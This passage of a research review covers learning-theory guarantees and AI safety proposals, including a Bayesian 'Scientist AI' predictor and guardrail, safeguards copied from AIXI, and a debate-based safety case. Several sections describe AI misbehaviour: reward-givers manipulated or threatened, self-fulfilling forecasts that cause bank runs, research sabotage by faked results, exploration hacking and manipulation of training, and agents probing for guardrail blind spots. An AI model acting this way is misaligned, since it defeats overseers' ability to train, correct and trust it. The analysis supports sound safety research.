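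The criterion is unsafe in a world with traps. It requires the agent to keep testing any hypothesis that keeps predicting higher rewards, and to ignore how its choices affect later rounds. The agent therefore takes the same endless risks that destroy asymptotically optimal agents.

Oesterheld and colleagues compare their criterion with bounded optimality. Agents that meet their criterion are easier to construct than boundedly optimal ones, but behave sensibly only in the limit. Their work draws on logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims with limited computation. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that logical induction gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a task.

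### Computation as something to learn about

Kosoy's metacognitive agents can act in the outside world and also run programs and observe the results, so they learn about computations by experiment, as they learn about anything else. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* assumes that running most programs does no lasting harm, which makes trial and error much safer inside the computer than outside it. An agent could use what it learned there to plan better in a world with traps. This is still a research direction, and such planning remains provably NP-hard in general. Kosoy proposes studying how good an efficient approximation could be.

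Kosoy's work on compositional learning addresses the problem of very large numbers of states. A world of 100 objects with ten possible states each has 10^100 combined states, so the regret bound for UCRL2 would be useless there. If the objects do not interact, 100 lists of ten states are enough to describe them. Kosoy wants a language for describing environments that lets learning and planning algorithms use such structure. In one candidate, designers describe an environment by combining separate parts and arranging processes by timescale. A computer can then find the best policy in time polynomial in the length of the description. As of 2023, Kosoy listed regret bounds for that language as future work.

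Cataltepe and Kosoy develop a related language for automata, simple machines with a finite number of states. They prove elementary results about its running time and what it can express. PulseAugur carries Kosoy's announcement of *Stringological sequence prediction I*, the first of several planned papers that Kosoy considers the first major progress in this direction. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy hopes that compositional learning will explain why deep learning generalizes, or lead to competing algorithms with strong guarantees.

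### Is bounded optimality a good target?

The main advantage of this target is that a theorem about a program on a machine needs no further approximation step. Approximate inference, limited search, trained weights and rounding are all features of the program or the machine, so V already includes their effects, as well as any loss from delay. The remaining assumptions are about the environment and the accuracy of the designers' description of the machine.

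The best program for a limited machine may also look quite unlike the ideal agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If unlimited reasoners play a known number of rounds, always defecting is the only equilibrium. Russell and Subramanian cite Neyman's theorem that a mostly cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are automata with few enough states. They suspect, without proof, that speeding up a calculatively rational design is a poor way to reach a bounded-optimal one.

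The most obvious objection is that nobody knows the best program. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of about 10^(20 million) programs. Russell and Subramanian concede that they found optimal programs only for very simple agents, and that strict bounded optimality is probably difficult to achieve for larger classes. They reply that designers can settle for asymptotic optimality and build large systems from components that have it. Training a large network is also a search for a good program of a fixed size, but we usually can't tell how close the result is to the best one.

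The result also depends on which environments the designers consider. If letters arrived exactly every 4.5 seconds, the program that is best for random arrivals would sort only 60% of them correctly, while the slow network alone would sort 90%. Traps can make the consequences much worse. In the earlier choice between a safe 0.9 per step and a risky 1, the bounded-optimal program takes the risky action even if the designers estimate a 5% chance that it leads to permanent ruin. The worst-case measure V* would favour the safe action, but it protects only against environments that the designers included.

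Asymptotic bounded optimality also has a problem with the constant k, because its guarantee is about a machine k times as fast as the real one, which the designers may not have. Suppose a car's controller would decide in half a second on a computer four times as fast as the one installed. On the installed computer it takes two seconds, so at 20 metres per second the car travels 40 metres before the decision instead of 10. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with an asymptotically optimal program "unless k were enormous". A known factor of four is manageable, since engineers can buy a faster computer. But if computers doubled in speed every two years, making up AIXItl's factor of 2^100 would take 200 years.

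The most serious safety objection is that a program can be optimal for the wrong utility function. The mail sorter's utility function treats a letter in the wrong bin as no worse than a rejected one, so the optimal program puts 21% of letters in the wrong bin. If each of those mistakes carried a penalty of 2 instead of 0, that program would score 0.27 per letter, while the slow network alone would score 0.42. More capable agents could do far more harm with a badly chosen reward. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* warns that a sufficiently intelligent agent may manipulate or threaten the people who reward it, and a program that succeeded at this would score higher.

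Defenders of bounded optimality can reply that it works with any utility function, including one with a severe penalty for catastrophe. A more reliable approach is to separate safety from performance. Designers could first restrict 𝓛_M to programs that provably never cause a specified harm, then look for the best program in that set. The braking monitor described earlier works similarly. If the designers fail to find the best program, they lose performance, but the safety proof still holds.

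## When has learning theory shaped practical algorithms, and what survived?

Few of the theorems described so far have led to software that people use, but some older learning theory has. UCT, for example, began with a theorem about bandits and led to the search in AlphaGo. Four other cases differ in how much of the original theorem still holds for the algorithm that people use.

| Case | Theorem | What people use | What survived |
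|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting | Weak classifiers can combine into one that is as accurate as desired | AdaBoost and its successors | The idea, and a guarantee about the training data |
| Adaptive optimizers | Average regret goes to zero if losses are convex | Adam | The idea |
| Trust regions | Every update improves the policy | PPO | The idea |
| Differential privacy | One person's data hardly affects the trained model | Training with added noise | The guarantee, if the code is correct |

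### Boosting

In 1988, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether you can always build a strong learner from a weak one. A weak learner is a training method whose classifiers do slightly better than chance on any mix of examples. They might be wrong 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question. A strong learner can make the error as small as desired, given enough data.

Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that weak classifiers, which do only slightly better than chance, can be combined into a highly accurate one. His method trains three classifiers and takes a majority vote. The second trains on a mix of examples, half of which the first classifies correctly, and the third trains on examples where the first two disagree. If each has an error of at most p, the vote has an error of at most 3p² − 2p³, which is 35.2% when p is 40%. The method can then combine three of these votes in the same way.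 Six levels of voting, with 729 weak classifiers, reduce the error to at most about 0.24%.

Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, gave a much more practical method called AdaBoost:

1. Give every training example the same weight.
2. Train a weak classifier on the weighted examples and measure its weighted error, e.
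3. Multiply the weight of each example it got wrong by (1−e)/e, rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and return to step 2.

At an error of 40%, the factor is 1.5. The misclassified examples then carry half of the total weight, so the next classifier has to find a different pattern to beat chance. The final answer is a vote in which more accurate classifiers count for more. If e_t is the error in round t, the share of training examples that the vote gets wrong is at most

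$$\prod_{t} 2\sqrt{e_t(1-e_t)}$$

If the error in each round is 40%, each round multiplies the bound on training error by about 0.98. After 452 rounds the bound is below one in 10,000, so a vote trained on 10,000 examples gets all of them right.

AdaBoost measures every e_t as it runs, so the user can calculate this bound without assuming anything about the weak learner. But the bound covers only the training examples. Freund and Schapire's bound for new examples gets worse with every round, which suggests that long runs will fit accidents of the training data and do worse on new data (overfitting).

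In practice, adding boosted trees often keeps reducing the error on new examples even after the training error reaches zero. On a standard dataset of printed letters, a single decision tree misclassified 13.8% of new examples. Five boosted trees made no mistakes on the training data and misclassified 8.4% of new examples, while 1,000 trees misclassified only 3.1%.

The best-known explanation uses the margin, which is the share of the vote for the right answer minus the share for the most popular wrong one. The smallest margin on the letters rose from 0.14 with five trees to 0.55 with 1,000, and a bound based on margins does not get worse with more rounds. But that bound is too loose to account for the measured errors. Leo Breiman also built a variant of AdaBoost that had larger minimum margins but did worse on new data. AdaBoost often overfits when many training labels are wrong, because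 it keeps adding weight to the mislabelled examples.

Theorists have since found algorithms with better guarantees than AdaBoost's. In *Optimal Weak to Strong Learning*, Larsen and Ritzert (2022) gave a method that needs as little data as possible, up to a constant factor. *AdaBoost is not an Optimal Weak to Strong Learner* (2023) proves that AdaBoost sometimes needs more, by at least a logarithmic factor. *The Many Faces of Optimal Weak-to-Strong Learning* (2024) argues that researchers should also compare the optimal methods by experiment. By then, many practitioners had moved from AdaBoost to gradient boosting, which also adds small trees one at a time but chooses each to reduce a loss function. Gradient boosting grew partly out of a link between AdaBoost and logistic regression, which Schapire (2002) reviews in *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning*.

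### Adam and its incorrect proof

Most large neural networks are trained with optimizers that descend from online convex optimization. In that theory, an algorithm chooses parameters at each step and then receives a convex (bowl-shaped) loss function. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed parameters. Gradient descent with suitable step sizes has regret of order √T after T steps, so its average regret per step goes to zero as T grows.

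AdaGrad, introduced in 2011, divides each parameter's step by the square root of the sum of its squared past gradients. Suppose one parameter has a gradient of 1 at every step, and another has a gradient of 1 at every hundredth step and 0 otherwise. After 10,000 steps, AdaGrad divides the first parameter's steps by 100 and the second's by 10. The second parameter, which might belong to a rare word, can therefore change more each time the word appears. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) traces how later optimizers changed this method.

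AdaGrad's sum never shrinks, so its steps can become too small to train a deep network. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba addressed this in 2014 with Adam, which uses a moving average instead:

$$v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2,\qquad x_{t+1}=x_t-\alpha_t\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}$$

Here g_t is the gradient, m_t is a moving average of recent gradients, and α_t is the step size. At the usual setting of β₂ = 0.999, v_t depends mostly on the last few thousand steps.

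Kingma and Ba offered a proof that Adam's average regret goes to zero. Reddi and colleagues found that the proof assumes α_t/√v_t never increases. This is true of AdaGrad, but in Adam the ratio can increase because v_t can fall quickly after a large gradient.

A version of their counterexample has one parameter, x, between −1 and 1. The loss is 3x at every third step and −x at the other two. Over three steps these add up to x, so the best setting is −1. Suppose β₂ is 0.1 and m_t is the latest gradient. The large gradient also increases the number it is divided by, so it moves x down by only 1.05 step sizes. The two small gradients then move x up by 0.76 and 0.97. Adam therefore moves x up by a net 0.68 step sizes every three steps and ends up at 1, the worst setting.

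Reddi and colleagues proposed AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest v_t so far. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found a mistake in AMSGrad's proof and supplied a new one. AMSGrad now has the guarantee that Adam lacks, but Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, observe that Adam still seems to be more widely used.

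Heilman and Mohanty also prove that for any fixed settings of Adam's two moving averages, some sequence of losses with slopes no steeper than 3 keeps Adam's average regret above zero. Their example uses slopes of 2+δ, −1 and −1. At Adam's usual settings, it works only if δ is below about 0.00005, so the average regret is tiny, less than 0.00004 per step.

A deep network's loss is not convex, so neither the original theorem nor the corrected one could explain Adam's success there. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, trace much of that success to the large number of rare words in language. Gradient descent learns rare words slowly, while Adam is less sensitive to how often a word appears. They reproduced the effect in image classifiers and linear models with similarly imbalanced data. *Provable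 Benefit of SignGD* (2025) lists rival explanations, including unusually large gradient noise, and cites evidence that carefully tuned gradient descent can nearly match Adam when batches are small. If Kunstner and colleagues are right, Adam kept AdaGrad's advantage with rare features but not its guarantee.

Muon, an optimizer from 2024, also has roots in theory. According to *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026), developers increasingly use it to train large language models. The gradient for one layer is a matrix made up of separate directions, each with a strength. If the strengths are 100 and 1, gradient descent moves 100 times as far in the first direction as in the second. Muon sets all the strengths to roughly 1, so it moves about equally far in both.

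The theoretical argument limits the update's spectral norm, which is the most the update can change the layer's output for an input of length 1. Among updates within that limit, the one with equal strengths reduces the loss fastest, at least for very small steps. This argument doesn't require a convex loss, but it doesn't show that training will converge. Muon also fails on Heilman and Mohanty's counterexample. With a single parameter, Muon uses only the sign of the averaged gradient, so two small pushes in the wrong direction outweigh a large one in the right direction. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* cites other cases in which Muon slows down late in training or fails to converge. Researchers are still trying to explain why Muon often outperforms Adam, as in *Spectral Allocation* (2026).

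### From TRPO to PPO

In reinforcement learning, a program that wants to improve its policy has data only from the old policy, while the new policy may visit different states. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, prove a bound that accounts for this:

$$\eta(\pi')\;\ge\;L(\pi')-\frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D$$

η(π′) is the new policy's expected total discounted reward, and L(π′) is an estimate of it that assumes the new policy visits the same states as the old one. D is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state. ε is the largest advantage, the amount by which one action can be better or worse than the old policy's average in the same state. If an update makes the right-hand side larger than the old policy's reward, the new policy is certain to be better.

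At γ = 0.99, the coefficient of D is about 40,000ε. A change of size D can raise L by at most 141ε√D, so the bound can never certify an update with D above about 0.000013 nats. Schulman and colleagues note that steps this cautious would be very small. They made the first three replacements below, and Schulman later made the fourth with other colleagues at OpenAI:

1. A fixed limit on D took the place of the penalty. The designers choose the limit by experiment.
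2. The average divergence over states that the old policy visited took the place of the largest divergence, since no program can check every state. With this change, the method is TRPO, short for trust region policy optimization.
3. Samples and simple approximations took the place of exact averages.
4. Clipping took the place of the limit. This is PPO, or proximal policy optimization, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced as a simpler alternative to TRPO.

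Clipping uses the ratio r of an action's new probability to its old one, for actions that the old policy took. If the action was better than average, PPO stops rewarding further increases in its probability once r exceeds 1.2. If it was worse than average, PPO stops rewarding further decreases once r falls below 0.8.

A weaker guarantee holds after the second replacement. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves that an update with average divergence δ can reduce total reward by at most √(2δ)γε/(1−γ)², where ε is now the new policy's largest average advantage in any state. With δ at 0.01, γ at 0.99 and ε at only 0.1, the bound is 140. This is vacuous if rewards lie between 0 and 1, because the total then cannot exceed 100.

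PPO's clipping does not keep r within its limits. The two policies are identical at the start of each round, so r is 1 everywhere and clipping has no effect on the first step, however large that step is. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that the largest ratio consistently exceeded the limit during training, although the average KL divergence stayed small. Their TRPO runs used limits of 0.04 to 0.13 nats on average divergence, at least 3,000 times the largest change the original theorem could certify.

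They also found nine details in the standard PPO code that the PPO paper hardly mentions or leaves out, such as rescaling rewards and lowering the learning rate over time. To see how much these details mattered, they added them to TRPO and removed them from PPO. The table gives average rewards on three simulated walking and hopping tasks.

| Method | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
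| PPO with code details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with code details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with code details but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

The code details raised scores by 9% to 76%. With them, PPO was 8% better than TRPO on one task, 2% better on another and 22% worse on the third.

In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues reported a score of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty, on a scale where a random policy gets 0, which made clipping seem essential. When Engstrom and colleagues tuned the unclipped version separately, its best learning rates were 5 to 7.5 times lower than PPO's. A lower learning rate also keeps updates small, so it may have had much of the same effect as clipping.

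According to *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), PPO and its variants are now the standard way to train language models by reinforcement learning. The original theorem does not apply to this training because developers do not discount rewards within an answer, which makes γ equal to 1 and the penalty coefficient infinite.

Qi and colleagues also show that r poorly measures how much a language model has changed. If a token's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, r is 100, far outside the limits, though the model has moved only about 0.1% of its probability. If another token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, r is 0.81, within the limits, though the model has moved 19%. They replaced r with an estimate of the actual divergence, and training became more stable.

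Attempts to restore the guarantee have made progress, but the bounds are still weak. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider a 4,096-token answer where the divergence is at most 0.0001 nats at each token. The classical bound allows the estimated improvement to be wrong by as much as 1,677, although the reward cannot exceed 1. Their best bounds for the same example are 8.2 and 4.1, depending on what else is known about the change. With the same total divergence, the 8.2 bound would fall below 1 only if no token's divergence exceeded about 0.0000015 nats.

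### Differentially private training

Training is differentially private if adding or removing one person's record hardly changes the probability of any outcome. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of trained models,

$$P(M(D)\in S)\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S)+\delta$$

M is the training algorithm, ε is the privacy loss and δ is a small allowance, such as 0.00001. Suppose an attacker guesses whether Alice's record was in the training data, and wrongly says yes 1% of the time when it was absent. If ε is 1, the attacker can correctly say yes at most about 2.7% of the time when it was present.

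The standard algorithm, DP-SGD, makes two changes to ordinary training. At each step, it shortens any example's gradient that is longer than a fixed length C to length C. It then sums the gradients and adds random noise proportional to C. One record can shift the sum by at most C, and the noise hides a shift of that size.

DP-SGD's privacy proof needs a limit on each example's influence, which the algorithm's own code imposes. The proof works for any network and any data because it does not depend on what the network learns. Adam's theorem needs convex losses, and TRPO's needs a limit on divergence in every state. A programmer cannot make either condition true by adding a line of code.

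The guarantee also composes, so engineers can calculate a total privacy loss from the losses at each step. It survives later processing too, which means nothing anyone does with the finished model can weaken it unless they return to the original data.

Better mathematics has made the guarantee much more useful. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) gives an example with 400 passes through the data. An earlier composition theorem put ε at 24.22, which would allow the attacker's true positives to outnumber false positives by 33 billion to one. For the same algorithm and noise, a new method of adding up the losses put ε at 2.55, or about 13 to one.

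The noise makes models less accurate, and the guarantee limits only how much a model depends on any one record. A private model can still give harmful advice or reveal facts about people in general.

The guarantee can also fail if the code is wrong. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited a program with a claimed ε of 0.21. They trained 100,000 models on a set of handwritten digits and another 100,000 on the same set plus one mislabelled image. Their test identified the image as training data for 4,922 of the models trained with it and 174 of those trained without it. The first count is about 28 times the second, while an ε of 0.21 allows a ratio of only about 1.2. They concluded with near certainty that the true ε was above 2.79.

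When calculating how much noise to add, the program divided by the batch size one time too many, so with 4,096 examples in a batch, the noise was 4,096 times too small. Correcting the mistake made the model much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in other programs. They estimate that training 1,000 models, which would take about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the claim.

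Such mistakes are still common. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. Their tool runs a program on one dataset and saves the output of each noisy step. It then runs the program again with one record added or removed, and replays the same noisy outputs. If anything that should not depend on private data changes, the program has leaked information. The tool also checks whether the inputs to each noisy step changed by more than the program allows for.

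In one library, the noise formula gave zero at certain settings, which removed the privacy protection entirely. Rounding errors can also invalidate privacy proofs, as they can proofs about verified networks. An audit can refute a privacy claim but can't prove one, and Cebere and colleagues stopped at the first bug they found in each implementation, so there may be other bugs.

### The selection problem

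These four theories are famous because engineers used them, so they are weak evidence of how often theory is useful. A field could produce these four successes whether one theory in ten changes practice or one in ten thousand. A fair estimate would require taking, say, every learning-theory paper from a single year and counting how many changed what engineers do.

The same histories contain a few theories that changed little, though these are harder to find. AMSGrad repaired Adam's guarantee without replacing Adam. The optimal boosting methods arrived about 25 years after AdaBoost, and experiments were still needed to show whether they were better in practice. Cebere and colleagues report that programming languages designed to check privacy proofs automatically have had little practical use, because engineers would have to learn an unfamiliar language and rewrite working systems.

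Theory can also get too much credit for an algorithm's success. Many people attributed PPO's advantage over TRPO to clipping, which had a theoretical motivation, until Engstrom and colleagues tested the code details separately. Adam became popular while its convergence proof was wrong, so the theorem cannot explain why it worked.

A useful guarantee survived in two of the four cases, AdaBoost and DP-SGD. AdaBoost measures the errors that its training bound depends on, and DP-SGD enforces the limit that its privacy proof requires. Four cases can only suggest a pattern, but if guarantees generally survive only when the program can check or enforce the conditions they depend on, that is discouraging for most of the safe agents described earlier. For example, a programmer could write the Golden Handcuffs agent's rule for calling a mentor in a few lines, but the rule depends on an incomputable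 value, so the program could not check that it was following the rule.

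## How can theory constrain the AI systems that engineers build?

AdaBoost and differentially private training kept useful guarantees because the program can check or enforce the conditions those guarantees depend on. Researchers are now trying four ways to apply similar theoretical constraints to much larger AI systems. Some train a system toward a target that theory recommends. Others copy a safeguard from an agent with a safety proof. Still others prove where training would end up if it ran to completion, then test whether it has reached that point. The most restrictive approach is to reject any design that theory shows to be unsafe or that lacks a safety proof.

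### Training toward the Bayesian posterior

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Scientist AI Predictor, a system with no goals of its own that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its training loss reaches zero only if every answer matches the Bayesian posterior for a fixed set of data.

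A labelling step separates claims from facts in the training data. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the data record that the website made this claim, not that the Earth is flat. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs count as facts. The Predictor also has to estimate whether each claim is true, because the truth may help explain why people made it. An ordinary language model learns to continue human text, which may include imitating deception or a drive for self-preservation. The labels are meant to make the Predictor treat such text as evidence about people instead of copying it.

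Training must also never reward the Predictor for what its answers cause. Suppose a bank has a 30% chance of failing if the Predictor publishes a forecast of 30%, and a 99% chance if it publishes 99%, because depositors would panic. Both forecasts are accurate, but if training rewarded accuracy measured after publication, 99% would score better, with an average loss of 0.06 nats instead of 0.61, and the Predictor could learn to cause bank runs. Bengio and colleagues therefore rule out any such feedback, including choosing between versions of the Predictor by how well they performed in use. When several forecasts would each prove accurate, ordinary code outside the Predictor chooses between them by explicit, audited criteria, such as a lower risk of harm.

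The same code acts as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold α. The log-odds of an event with probability p are ln(p/(1−p)), so adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

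### How rare are dangerous predictors?

The main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a limit set by the designers, as judged by the exact posterior. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share within a band. At every step of training,

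$$P(\text{the Predictor is dangerous})\;\le\;C\,R$$

The proof is that the share of dangerous Predictors is at most CR in every band, so the average over the bands is also at most CR. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If C is instead a billion, the bound is 1, so it rules nothing out.

Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody can directly compute either number in practice, so the argument depends on reasons to think they are small. They argue that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users takes 100 wrong judgements about each of them. If 1% of Predictors make any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000.

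They point out that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. Without independence, R could be enormously larger, because all of a network's answers come from the same weights and a single fault can produce thousands of mistakes. If one network in a million underestimates this harm in every conversation, the share of dangerous networks is at least one in a million, however many mistakes the harm requires. Such a fault can be simple. The guardrail compares the probability of harm if an answer goes out with the probability if it doesn't, so a Predictor that always gives the same value for both will never trigger it, as long as α is above zero. R is also the largest share in any band, so a single band in which half the Predictors are dangerous would make the bound useless.

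The argument for a small C is that no training signal favours dangerous Predictors, so training could concentrate on them only by accident. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many networks from different starting points and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would be much weaker evidence, because showing by sampling alone that the dangerous share is below one in a billion would take about 3 billion networks.

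A simpler result, which does not rely on these arguments, holds in the limit. If the Predictor converges to the exact posterior on the questions it will face in use, and the exact posterior would be safe with the guardrail in place, then the Predictor eventually becomes safe too. But the paper assumes this convergence, and earlier sections showed that a network can come very close to Bayesian predictions on average and still miss a rare danger.

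The other condition also needs checking, because limiting the effect of each answer does not limit their total effect. With α at 0.01, a thousand answers could each add almost 0.01 to the log-odds. If the effects add up, they could raise the chance of harm from one in a million to about 2%.

The labelling step exists only as a list of requirements, and Bengio and colleagues leave most experiments to future work. Money is now available for those experiments, since LawZero (2026), the nonprofit that Bengio founded, announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany in September 2026. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems, such as Claude and Gemini.

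That first use would expose the Predictor to a kind of attack that the theorem does not cover. A capable agent might search for harmful actions that its guardrail wrongly classifies as safe, as the attackers searched for positions that KataGo misjudged. Bengio and colleagues expect their design to resist some adversarial inputs, but they exclude such inputs from the safety argument, along with misuse and honest mistakes.

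### Copying a safeguard from a proved agent

AIXI Labs plans to adapt safeguards from cautious versions of AIXI to agents built on language models. Its founders think this could succeed only if superintelligence takes slightly longer to arrive and alignment turns out to be easy. They also expect to learn from failures, because attacking their own safeguards could reveal more sophisticated problems than today's agents show.

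Engineers could easily copy the Golden Handcuffs agent's rule of calling a mentor when its estimated value drops too low. The agent's prior is harder to copy. It includes worlds in which each unprecedented event leads to a terrible reward, so the agent avoids such events. A network trained only on rewards between 0 and 1 has nothing comparable to make it predict a terrible reward in a new situation, so its estimate may stay high and never trigger a call to the mentor.

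Engineers could add artificial training episodes in which some event leads to a very low reward. To cover every event that a 20-bit program can detect, they might need about a million kinds of episode, and each extra bit would double that number. They would hope that the network learns a general caution about novelty from far fewer. They would have to test whether it does, because this doesn't follow from the theorem about the original agent.

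The nearest practical evidence comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from fixed records before it acts. A 2020 method called conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated value of actions that rarely appear in the records. This helps with errors like the earlier one in which a planner chose a fatal action because its model had little data on that action. But the theory behind the method is about value estimates and does not guarantee that the agent will avoid unprecedented events. The cautious agents tested in earlier sections used exact inference over short lists of hypotheses, and AIXI Labs reported no experiments of its own when it announced its plan.

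A reader who commented on the lab's announcement saw little reason to think that companies' systems are converging on AIXI, and argued that AIXI solves a different problem from the one companies face. Because developers use reward to signal what they want, the commenter compared their problem to an assistance game, in which a person knows the goal and a machine has to infer it from the person's behaviour. On this view, companies train models on human text and then on short tasks because people can judge short tasks fairly easily, and because training on text first makes it easier to predict how a model will generalize. Companies would have little reason to switch to a method that communicated their intentions less well, even if it produced a more powerful reward maximizer.

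The founders mostly respond to a different worry, that their research could make AI more capable. They come closest to answering the objection when they call language models the best known approximation of AIXI, which the lab wants a theory to explain. They add that they would, if anything, advise against training language models to be more like AIXI. They don't explain in either reply why a system trained to follow people's intentions would come to ignore them.

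The commenter suggests making progress by finding a series of agents that get steadily better at assistance games until one starts ignoring the person's signals, as AIXI would. Without such a demonstration, a safeguard copied from AIXI is a reasonable idea to test, but the proof adds little to the test results.

### Proving where training leads, and testing whether it got there

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have given the most detailed account of how a theorem and measurements could support each other. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their example is an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The system works for 12 hours in a data centre with no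 outside connection and sends back a research paper, and engineers then reset the data centre.

The company trains the system through debate. One copy, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, assigns each a probability. They then focus on one of these claims, which the prover splits again, and continue until they reach a question simple enough for a human, or a model imitating one, to judge. If each claim splits into ten and there are six levels, a complete check would involve a million final questions, but a debate reaches only one of them. The company hopes that honesty is the best strategy for both debaters, so that training for reward also trains honesty.

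The argument has four parts, each with its own mixture of proof and measurement.

| Claim | What someone has to prove | What someone has to measure | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training has nearly reached the game's global equilibrium, where neither debater can gain much by changing its policy | Debaters with realistic computing power can reach it | Whether rewards have stopped rising | Good strategies that the debaters never tried |
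| In that equilibrium, the system is rarely wrong | Debate gives nearly the same answers as the complete check | How often the judges are wrong | Small errors in probabilities might change the answer |
| The system stays as accurate in use | Continued training limits the total loss | Whether updates come often enough | A single error might do great harm |
| The setting can tolerate the remaining errors | Nothing further | How many bad actions it takes to cause serious harm | The errors might be coordinated |

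Earlier proofs show that debaters with unlimited computation can help a limited judge answer extremely hard questions. Real debaters, with limited computation, might win with an argument that contains a flaw neither side can find in a reasonable time. Buhl and colleagues believe that the split between prover and estimator avoids this problem, but only when small changes in the estimated probabilities leave the final answer unchanged. They cite experiments in which debate helped judges who had less information than the debaters. Experiments where this gap was small or absent have not shown the same benefit.

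The weakest step is the claim that training has reached the right equilibrium. Rewards level off whenever a system stops finding improvements, whether or not better strategies exist. Suppose a better strategy comes up by chance once in a billion debates. Over 10 million debates, the system has only about a 1% chance of trying it even once, so the reward curve would look just as flat as if no better strategy existed.

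A capable system might also avoid such strategies deliberately, so that training does not reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and regard it as the main danger. Training could also get stuck at a local optimum, and they have no good evidence that it won't. A system might manipulate its own training by exploiting how the updates work, though they assume that a slightly superhuman system could not.

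Buhl and colleagues suggest several tests for exploration hacking. In one, engineers freeze the prover and keep training the estimator against it. If the prover's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that the prover was already playing well. But the test could miss the problem if the estimator holds back too, which is possible because both debaters start from the same model. They do not yet know how to get a reliable guarantee.

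Even a successful argument would allow some errors. If the training objective is perfect, continuing to train the system during use limits its total loss to roughly ρk√T, where ρ is the most that one decision can lose, k is the number of decisions between updates, and T is the total number of decisions. With a million decisions, updates every 100 decisions and at most 0.001 lost per decision, the total loss is limited to about 100 out of a possible 1,000. If one decision could lose all 1,000, the bound would be 100 million, which is useless. The argument fails where there are traps, meaning states from which the system cannot recover, so Buhl and colleagues isolate the system in a data centre and reset it regularly.

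They conclude that nobody can yet make a strong safety argument from this sketch. In its research agenda, UK AISI asks whether researchers could use learning theory to detect that a model is stuck at a local minimum, and whether some learning rate would guarantee that debate training reaches an honest equilibrium. It also asks whether a system could debate possible actions before taking one, which might extend the method to settings where a single error matters.

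Several of the institute's researchers have continued this work outside government. In June 2026, they and researchers from Timaeus, a group that studies how networks learn, launched a nonprofit called Sequent (Clark, *Import AI 461*). Two weeks later it changed its name to Resolution because a formal verification startup was already using the name Sequent (Irving, *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*). By the time of Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, it had raised $160 million and had almost 30 staff.

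Resolution aims to prove where training leads under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible, rather than prove guarantees for neural networks. One of its research topics is which equilibria practical training can reach, since debate is useless if training can't reach its safe equilibrium. But Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* rules out large training runs, so tests on the largest models will depend on the companies that train them.

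### Ruling designs out

Theory can influence engineering by showing that a popular safeguard can fail, even if it certifies nothing. For example, an agent can stay close to a learned model of human behaviour and still act in ways no human would. A counterexample does not prove that a particular system will fail, and engineers were right not to abandon the Adam optimizer because of one. Counterexamples are more useful when an experiment shows the same mechanism in a real model, as the silent-teacher experiment did for agents kept close to a base policy.

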